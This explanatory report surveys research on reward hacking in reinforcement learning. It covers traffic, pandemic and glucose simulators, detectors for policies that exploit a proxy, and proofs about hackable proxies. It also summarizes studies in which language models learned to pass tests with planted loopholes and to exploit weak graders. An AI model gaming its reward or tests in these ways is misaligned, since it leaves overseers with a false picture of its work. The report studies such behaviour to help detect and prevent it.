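In the worked examples, the agent always finds the exact optimum of its proxy. Real agents vary in ability, and Pan and colleagues studied how that affects the damage. They used four simulators:

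- **Traffic.** The agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. It sees the position and speed of its own cars and their neighbours, and sets its cars' acceleration. In one layout, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. In the other, four lanes narrow to two and then one.
- **COVID.** The agent sees daily test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules. There are five levels.
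- **Glucose.** Every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

They wrote nine proxies for these, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. The table shows whether the true reward fell as they enlarged the agent's neural network, and whether it fell suddenly.

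| Simulator | Kind of error | Proxy | True reward falls | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measure | Uses average velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
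| COVID | Measure | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Measure | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measure | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did damage, while three of the four wrong measures and the single error of scope did. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer, and the queue example shows that a large enough error in a weight can be ruinous. The categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as a wrong measure, but it could equally be called an error of scope, because the proxy covers too little.

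In the best-known case, small networks learned to merge their cars from an on-ramp onto a highway, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average velocity because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. In an invented example with nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp, the average is 25 metres per second if merging brings all ten cars to that speed. If the ramp car stops and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27. Average commute time would reveal the problem, because the car on the ramp never finishes its trip.

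In the COVID simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. But the networks also imposed rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which the true reward penalizes as politically damaging.

The glucose agent's proxy was the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Many people would prefer the proxy here, so the case is more an example of two conflicting goals than of an agent doing harm.

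In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting was harmless on average. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, even though they shot less. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues call an agent's ability to search among policies its *optimization power*. They varied it mainly through network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. They also tried three other ways:

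- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same proxy had done no damage when they enlarged the network.
- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, they rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID simulator, they increased random testing so that the agent knew more about the spread of infection. The proxy reward changed little and the true reward fell slightly.

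The effect of precision is easy to reproduce in the queue by restricting the speeds that the server can choose. The next table is an original calculation that does this using the proxy with w = 1/100.

| Available speeds | Speed chosen | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 2 | 2.01 | 3.0 |
| Multiples of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.5 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 11.1 |

A server limited to whole numbers behaves perfectly even when its reward is wrong by a factor of 100, because it cannot carry out the bad policy that the reward favors. So good behaviour from a limited agent is weak evidence that its reward is right.

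In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. On the ramp, for instance, the agent's cars merged when the network was smaller but did not merge at all past that size. Extrapolating the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolation alone cannot keep such systems safe.

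They also checked whether their proxies were simply bad. In most cases they tested, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. The exception was the most famous example, the on-ramp with average velocity as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. In their appendix, the pairs with negative correlation showed the most reward hacking, and the very highly correlated pairs showed none.

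### Trying to detect the change

If the designer cannot observe the true reward, problematic policies have to be detected another way. Pan and colleagues framed this as a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks. For the on-ramp with the velocity proxy, the network had a single hidden layer of four units.

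Their detectors run the unknown policy and compare its choices with those the trusted policy would have made in the same situations. They measure the difference between the two policies' probability distributions using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, then take either the average or the range over the run. The figures below are the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

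| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong measure | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. Getting respectable results on all of them would mean picking the best detector for each task, which requires knowing the correct labels in advance. The figures are also rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one of the researchers labelled them. More fundamentally, the detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so they can also flag a policy that is much better.

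### What later work confirmed and qualified

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. They count a policy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Average velocity meets this requirement because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down once the agent parks its cars on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

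The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy plus best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

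The second column confirms that training on the proxy alone does serious damage in traffic and in the pandemic. For glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the rewards, making health the true reward and money the proxy, so their result is not a replication. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same reversed version. Researchers continue to test remedies on these tasks, including traffic and the pandemic in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

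The penalty in the third column discourages the agent from entering situations the base policy rarely visits. It worked better than penalizing unusual actions, and the glucose simulator shows why. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal action by action, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. This may also help explain the weak results of Pan's detectors, which compare actions. The penalized agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in traffic and glucose but fell far short of them in the pandemic simulator. The table somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it shows the penalty strength that worked best for each simulator, which a designer could not identify without the true reward.

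Agreement on familiar behaviour can mislead in other settings too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with a reference judge on a fixed set of human stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a judge that answered directly reached a higher peak score from the same reference judge. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

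In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward harder lowers the true reward, using small problems that they could solve by dynamic programming. They generated gridworlds, random decision problems and trees, paired each true reward with a range of proxies, and gradually moved the policy from random behaviour to the proxy's optimum. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. Because the rewards were randomly generated, this figure doesn't show how often a human designer would run into the effect. Stopping early, based on a limit on how much the two rewards could differ, prevented every such fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

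Evidence from language models is mixed on whether more capable agents do more damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same learned reward. The larger model gained less from training, but its true score peaked after almost the same amount of change from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weak grader to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on medical questions. Larger models scored higher with a stronger panel of graders, while the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

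Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a pattern closer to what Pan and colleagues saw in traffic, with much more exploitation in larger models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they trained models on programming problems using a test program with three planted loopholes. By the end of training, the share of solutions that passed the faulty tests but failed the real ones was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope, but the smallest model clearly behaved differently from the others.

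Their work also suggests that warning signs can precede such changes. At regular points in training, they showed the model fixed examples of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass a limited test, and how it could pass while being wrong. The model's ability to answer all three questions rose about 40 training steps before frequent cheating began. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5 percent of the time, those that scored high on these questions cheated 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, while those that scored low cheated 5 percent of the time. This method requires a model that can answer in words, so it would not have helped with the cars on the ramp.

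## Why a small error in the reward can ruin a policy

In the queue, halving or doubling the weight on waiting adds only 4 percent to the true cost, but an error in the reward can do far more harm in other problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment with three states and two actions in which a slightly wrong reward makes the worst possible policy score best.

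The paper studies an error that comes from confusing means with ends. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables, but if she dislikes them, she would rather have a healthier kind of ice cream.

### Three states

In the *common state*, the agent earns a reward of 0 per step. It can stay there or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and takes it to a *stepping-stone*. The stepping-stone earns −1 per step. The agent can stay there too, or it can move on to the *goal*, which earns a large reward M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state. (Marklund and colleagues call the stepping-stone the instrumental goal and the goal the terminal goal.)

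The right policy is to keep moving. A round trip then takes 1/ε steps in the common state on average, one at the stepping-stone and one at the goal, so the average reward is

J = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

The worst policy is to go to the stepping-stone and stay there, which earns −1 per step, the lowest reward of any state.

These figures are original calculations for M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, so the right policy earns about 0.19 per step. If the proxy is correct in the common state and at the goal but gives x at the stepping-stone, staying there earns x per step, while a round trip earns 20 + x over 102 steps. Staying is therefore better under the proxy if x is more than 20/101, or about 0.198. The general threshold is εM/(1 + ε).

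At x = 0.19, the agent still follows the right policy, so the error doesn't reduce its true reward. At x = 0.2, it stays at the stepping-stone, which raises its proxy reward by 0.002 per step but lowers its true reward by 1.19 per step.

Whether the error is small depends on what we compare it with. Raising the reward at one state from −1 to 0.2 is a change of only 6 percent of M, the goal's reward, but it is more than six times the best average reward the agent can earn. The agent receives the goal's reward so rarely that an error much smaller than M can still outweigh everything the agent earns from the goal over time.

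### Conflating reward and value

The *value* of a state, written V\*, is the total reward, above or below the long-run average, that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it behaves optimally. The stepping-stone has a low reward but a high value because the long wait is over and the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with the value if

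c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c and k are there because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. The definition also assumes that V\* is not itself just a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

The table applies this to the example, again as an original calculation. Values are relative to the common state.

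| State | True reward | Value | Proxy at β = 0.05 | Proxy at β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping-stone | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

An agent trained on the proxy follows the right policy when β = 0.05 but stays at the stepping-stone when β = 0.10. The switch comes at β ≈ 0.061. This threshold is approximately 1/M + ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach.

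Marklund and colleagues prove this in their example for any degree of conflation β\* above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under a proxy that conflates reward and value to at least that degree has a true average reward of −1. How extreme M and ε must be depends on β\*, and in any one environment a sufficiently slight conflation is harmless. The proof in their extended version (2025) uses M > 9/β\*² and ε < β\*/3, which are much stricter conditions than necessary. For β\* = 0.1, M would have to be over 900, but in the table 20 is enough.

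Designers often reward useful intermediate steps to speed up learning, but these rewards can lead the agent away from the path a person would take. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent steering a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely without arriving.

Some ways of rewarding progress are safe. Marklund and colleagues point to a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in which the agent receives a bonus when it enters a valuable state and loses it when it leaves. The agent gets no further bonus for staying, and the bonuses and deductions cancel over a round trip, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Another way is to reward the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. In the three-state example, the agent gets a reward of −1.19 for every step it stays at the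 stepping-stone and 0 for moving on. But Knox and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on a learned approximation of the advantage did poorly in several environments.

### Policies as points in a triangle

Marklund and colleagues also explain the sudden switch with a picture. Each policy has a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each of the three states. The shares add up to 1, so we can plot the distribution as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for spending all the time in one state.

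The agent can reach only part of this triangle. It can spend all its time in the common state or at the stepping-stone, but with ε = 0.01 it can spend at most about 1 percent of its time at the goal. The attainable points therefore form a second, very flat triangle along the bottom of the first. Its corners correspond to the three simplest policies: stay in the common state, stay at the stepping-stone, and keep moving.

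Average reward is the sum, over all states, of the share of time spent in each state times its reward, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the picture. The best policy is the attainable point farthest in that direction, and some corner is always optimal. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner optimal. But a long edge connects two of the corners, one for moving and the other for staying at the stepping-stone. When the direction turns past the perpendicular to that edge, the best point jumps from one end to the other.

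The true reward points almost straight up towards the goal because M is large. The attainable triangle is so flat that the perpendicular is also nearly vertical. For M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a calculation made for this report puts the two only 2.9 degrees apart. The direction of V\* is 59 degrees from the true reward, on the far side of the perpendicular, so mixing a little of V\* into the reward moves it across the perpendicular.

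Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in any environment where the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward but can often visit some other states with high value and a reward well below average. However, they have proved the result only for the three-state example, and they think their formula for conflation is too restrictive to hold exactly in realistic settings.

### Rewards learned from human choices

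A proxy learned from human preferences can also conflate reward and value. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm then fits a reward function to their choices, assuming that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. Two clips that end before the robot reaches the treasure both have a total reward of zero, but most people would prefer the one in which the robot approaches it.

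Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding up the rewards in the clip and then adding the value of its final state. They consider pairs of single-move clips that start from the same state. The starting state's reward then cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the final states. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* up to a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

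In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the stepping-stone whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. The trip to the goal is worthwhile only if M is greater than 1, so the learned reward ruins the policy in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing. This result assumes that people judge values perfectly and that the clips are as short as possible. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

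For example, to complete the level in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A recording shows the proxy reward rising as the agent climbs. This fits the explanation well, because the agent can stay on the rung indefinitely but can finish the level only once. However, a single recording cannot rule out other faults in the learned reward.

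Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist first asks the patient to wait a minute before washing, then gradually lengthens the delay. If the therapist receives a learned reward for each short success, it can collect more reward from a patient who never improves than from one it cures, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward.

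Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to fit separate reward and value functions to the same choices and train the agent only on the reward. This requires comparisons that can distinguish reward from value. Clips of a single move from a shared starting state are not enough by themselves, because the reward cancels out.

### When no error is allowed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from a strict standard for when a proxy is safe to optimize. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and no improvement under the proxy can make the true reward worse.

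"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

The first proxy passes only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose instead that it can choose at random. It could clean only the attic, which scores 1 under both rewards. Or it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times out of ten, which scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy now ranks the two policies in the wrong order. (This extension is an original calculation.)

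The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any finite environment. If the agent can choose among all stationary policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. As in the triangle, when two rewards point in different directions, a short step from any point inside the attainable region can increase one and decrease the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because they still fill a small region with room for such a step. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not help either.

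The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies. There is then always a proxy that is unhackable without ranking all policies exactly as the true reward does, and without being constant. In the three-state example, we can work out which proxies qualify if the agent may not randomize:

| Proxy reward at the stepping-stone | Can the proxy reverse a ranking? | Best policy under the proxy |
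|---|---|---|
| −1 to just below 0 | No | Keep moving |
| 0 | No, but it ties two policies | Keep moving |
| Between 0 and 0.198 | Yes | Keep moving |
| Above 0.198 | Yes | Stay at the stepping-stone |

In the third row, the proxy wrongly ranks staying at the stepping-stone above staying in the common state. This error doesn't affect an agent that finds the optimum, but an agent that compares only those two policies would pick the worse one.

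As this row shows, a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even if training would never find that policy. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The definition also does not account for the size of the loss. In the queue, overweighting the cost of waiting by 1 percent makes the proxy hackable but raises the true cost by less than 0.001 percent.

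Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Correlation under a base policy

The definition of reward hacking from the previous section requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, because Laidlaw and colleagues want to separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. Training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward lowers the true reward, but few people would call this reward hacking, since the proxy was never plausible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts the same definition and proves that a policy optimal under its repaired rewards never does worse than the base policy.

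A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little on its own to prevent a bad policy. In the three-state example, a base policy that keeps moving but leaves the stepping-stone with a probability of only one half at each step earns about 0.175 per step. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the stepping-stone, its correlation with the true reward under this policy is 0.99, because the reward of 20 at the goal dominates both. The optimal policy under the proxy still earns a true reward of −1.

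Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from the base policy. Write ρ for the correlation, and σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. They prove that for any policy that visits only situations the base policy also visits,

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The term χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend on each state-action pair. For each pair, the ratio is the new policy's share divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's shares, minus 1. It becomes very large if the new policy spends much of its time on pairs that the base policy rarely visits.

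The agent cannot observe the true gain, but it can maximize the right-hand side by maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²). The penalty is therefore weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

In the three-state example, λ is 0.275. Staying at the stepping-stone would raise the proxy reward by 0.79 but incur a penalty of 2.78, so the agent doesn't do it. It doesn't adopt the right policy either, because copying the base policy scores best under this penalty. If the designer lowers λ below about 0.078, the agent goes straight to the stepping-stone and stays there. The penalty can therefore prevent the disaster here, but it can't produce an improvement at any strength. (These figures are original calculations, which apply the bound to average reward.) Laidlaw and colleagues prove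 a related limit, which is that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy beats the base policy under both rewards but no policy brings the right-hand side above zero.

In experiments, the penalty often helps. One test used a version of Tomato Watering in which the agent can reach a spot that makes every tomato look watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.86, and training on the proxy alone reduced this to 2.35. Penalizing unusual actions gave 6.33 at best, while penalizing unusual combinations of states and actions gave 9.17. Agents trained directly on the true reward reached only 8.54, so they evidently had not found the optimal policy.

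The other new test involved training a language model on a reward learned from human preferences. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, and the language model's answers became nonsensical. The χ² penalty raised the score to 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the standard penalty, which grows more slowly as the behaviour becomes more unusual. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs using the standard penalty.

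For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalizing unusual actions is equivalent to penalizing unusual situations, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, such penalties left the true reward almost the same as the base policy's.

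### Why the queue is more forgiving

In the queue, a server can reduce waiting a little by working a little harder, so a small change in the weight changes the best speed only slightly. In the three-state world, the best policy either stays where it is or jumps to the far end of a long edge.

For the constant-speed server, the best speed also lies at the bottom of a smooth cost curve, where a small deviation adds very little cost. If the proxy multiplies the cost of waiting by w, the extra true cost is roughly (ln w)²/4, so halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. In the three-state world, by contrast, the loss jumps from zero to total when the error passes the tipping point.

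The timing of the rewards matters too. In the queue, penalties for waiting and effort accrue continually and in similar amounts, so a small error in one remains small relative to the other. The three-state world has one large reward that the agent can collect only about once in a hundred steps, so a modest reward available at every step easily outweighs it.

We can test this in the queue by rewarding a means as if it were the end. Suppose the designer gives the server a bonus of 1 per unit of time for being busy, equal to the cost of keeping one customer waiting, reasoning that a busy server is getting customers served. We calculate that the best constant speed under this proxy is 1.88 instead of 2, and that the true cost rises by only 0.5 percent. Working slowly earns more of the bonus but lengthens the queue, and the cost of waiting soon exceeds the bonus. This protection depends on the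 proxy measuring the length of the queue. The earlier proxy lacked it because it recorded only whether anyone was present.

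## Why an agent can be too cautious to find the better policy

The failures in the last two sections all started with a wrong reward. In an exploration failure the reward is correct, but the better policy may look worse until the agent has followed it for some time. *Excessive caution* means avoiding an action that looks bad but would earn more reward in the long run. Dong and colleagues built a version of the service station with a correct reward, in which three reasonable agents never learn that fast service earns more in the long run.

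### A station with a reputation

As in Van Roy's 2024 notes, the prices are $1 per customer and $0.50 per step of fast service. This station holds at most one customer, and the fast mode always completes a service in one step. The slow mode is free and completes the service with probability 1/2 at each step, so it takes two steps on average.

Slow services also hurt the station's reputation. Let W be the length, in steps, of the slowest of the last 12 services. When the station is free, a new customer arrives at each step with probability

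0.1 + 0.9 · e^(−10(W − 1)).

This probability is 1 if all 12 services took a single step, so a new customer arrives as soon as the previous one leaves. If even one service took two steps, the probability is 0.10004, and that slow service keeps it low until 12 more customers have been served.

Serving everyone fast brings in $1 and costs $0.50 at every step, for an average reward of 0.50, the most the station can earn. A station that always works slowly has a good reputation for only one customer in 4,096, because a good reputation requires 12 services in a row that each take one step. The rest of the time, it serves a customer for two steps on average, then waits nine steps for the next one. It earns $1 every 11 steps, or 0.091 per step.

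Now suppose the agent mixes the modes, choosing fast with probability f at each step of a service. The chance that a service ends in one step is (1 + f)/2, so the chance that the last 12 all did is g = ((1 + f)/2)^12. The next customer takes 1 step to arrive if the reputation is good and about 10 if it is bad, which averages 10 − 9g. After paying for fast service, the station keeps 1/(1 + f) per customer on average. Dividing this by the average time per customer gives

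J(f) = 1/[(1 − f) + (1 + f)(10 − 9g)].

The values below are original calculations from this formula.

| Share of fast service (f) | Chance of a good reputation (g) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.066 |
| 0.62 | 8% | 0.065 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.069 |
| 0.88 | 48% | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 0.152 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.500 |

An agent that starts with slow service has to use the fast mode nearly 90% of the time before it earns as much as it did at the start. Almost all of the gain comes as that share rises through the last few percentage points to 100%.

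Dong and colleagues use a slightly different formula, based on the average arrival probability instead of the average wait. It gives the same reward at both ends but too high a reward in between, falling to a minimum of 0.076 near f = 0.35 and rising back to 0.091 near f = 0.57. The wait is the right quantity to average. For example, if half of the customers arrive under a good reputation and half under a bad one, the average wait is 5.5 steps, but the average arrival probability of 0.55 corresponds to a wait of only 1.8 steps. The three agents below make the same choice under either formula.

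### Three careful agents

All three agents begin by always serving slowly. They know how quickly each mode completes a service, and they raise f only if their analysis shows that this would increase the average reward.

The *static* agent measures the arrival probability during a long period of slow service, finds that it is about 0.1, and assumes that it will stay there. If it did, always serving fast would bring a customer every 10 steps instead of every 11 and halve the profit on each. The agent therefore predicts a reward of 0.05 for a policy that earns 0.50. Its data are accurate, but the agent cannot learn from them that its assumption is false, because they all come from slow service.

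The *slope* agent tries a small value of f for a while and measures how the average reward changes. That change includes any effect on arrivals, but the effect is tiny when f is small. Raising f from 0 to 0.1 increases the chance of a good reputation only from 0.02 to 0.08 percent, while fast service lowers the reward immediately. The slope at f = 0 is about −0.074, so the agent goes back to slow service.

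Dong and colleagues regard this agent as representative of policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in whichever direction raises the reward. REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, the algorithms that Walton and Nicolosi tried on a queue, belong to this family. Starting from a random choice between the modes, as an untrained neural network roughly does, would not help. At f = 0.5 the reward still falls as f rises, so following the slope leads back to slow service. Only an agent that starts above about 0.62 would climb to the best policy. (The original formula wrongly puts the turning point at 0.35, which would let a random starter escape.)

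The *curvature* agent also measures how the slope changes, fits a parabola to the reward at f = 0 and picks the best point on it. The parabola bends upwards, but it predicts a reward of 0.079 for always serving fast, so slow service still looks better. By the formula in the paper, the parabola returns almost exactly to its starting height at f = 1, and the agent rejects fast service by a tiny margin. Even careful measurements near f = 0 give very little information about the steep rise near f = 1.

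A short trial of fast service for everyone would have shown, at little cost, whether it earns more. Starting from a bad reputation, the station would have to serve 12 customers fast, at about 10 steps each. Over those 120 steps it would earn $6 instead of the $10.91 expected from slow service, so the trial would cost a little under $5. After that, it would earn an extra $0.41 per step and recover the cost in 12 steps. (These figures are original calculations.) None of the three agents runs this trial, because each requires evidence from slow or nearly slow service that fast service will earn more.

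### How optimism gets the agent out

The fourth agent of Dong and colleagues uses *optimistic Q-learning*. It observes only whether a customer is present, so it has two states and two actions and keeps four estimates. Each estimate, written Q(s, a), is the discounted future reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action it just took:

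Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) + β/√N(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" takes the larger of the two estimates for s′. N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried action a in state s. The step size α is 1 at the first try and shrinks as N grows, so later experiences change the estimate less. The discount factor γ is 1 − 1/τ, where τ is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

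The last term is the *optimism bonus*. For a fixed β, it is ten times smaller after 100 tries than after one. Without it, the rule would be ordinary Q-learning. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random.

All four estimates start at the highest possible value, so fast service looks excellent until the agent tries it. With a bad reputation, a fast step earns −0.40 on average and a slow step earns 0.05, so the estimate for fast service soon falls and the agent switches to slow service. But the bonus for slow service shrinks with each try, which lowers that estimate too. Once the estimate for slow service drops below the one for fast service, which still includes a larger bonus from earlier, the agent goes back to fast service.

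Eventually, 12 services in a row take one step each. Customers then arrive at every step, and a fast step earns 0.50 instead of −0.40. The estimate for fast service rises, so the agent keeps choosing it, which also keeps the reputation good. The agent probably discovers the benefit this way rather than by planning for it, because at step 100,000 in the simulations it was planning only about 15 steps ahead, and repairing a reputation takes 120.

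Dong and colleagues averaged 200 simulated runs. The optimistic agent eventually earned more reward than always serving slowly would, which is about what the three careful agents earn. The researchers had tuned τ and β for this example. With the values from their mathematical analysis, the optimistic agent took a very long time to reach the same improvement.

The size of the bonus explains much of the delay. The method assumes rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, so an estimate stays at its upper limit while the bonus is at least 1. In a calculation made for this report, the untuned bonus stays above 1 for roughly the first ten million steps. During that time, the agent picks its mode at random and earns about 0.066 per step, less than the careful agents. With the tuned values, the bonus at step 100,000 is below 1 for any action tried more than about 4,600 times.

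Their theorem gives little practical reassurance about this delay. When the agent's state includes everything that matters, the theorem limits regret to a multiple of T^(4/5) after T steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But with two states and two actions, the limit stays above the largest possible loss for about the first 4 × 10^16 steps. Because the station's agent cannot see its reputation, the theorem also allows an additional loss at every step. Dong and colleagues call regret bounds of this kind very weak and value them mainly for qualitative insight.

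### Bad luck that nobody corrects

The careful agents at the station measured everything correctly, but caution can also start with an unlucky result. Suppose a server tries a new way of working, and each try is equally likely to turn out 1 better or 1 worse than the old way, so the two are equal on average. If the first result is bad, the server returns to the old way permanently. If it is good, the server tries the new way once more and averages the two results.

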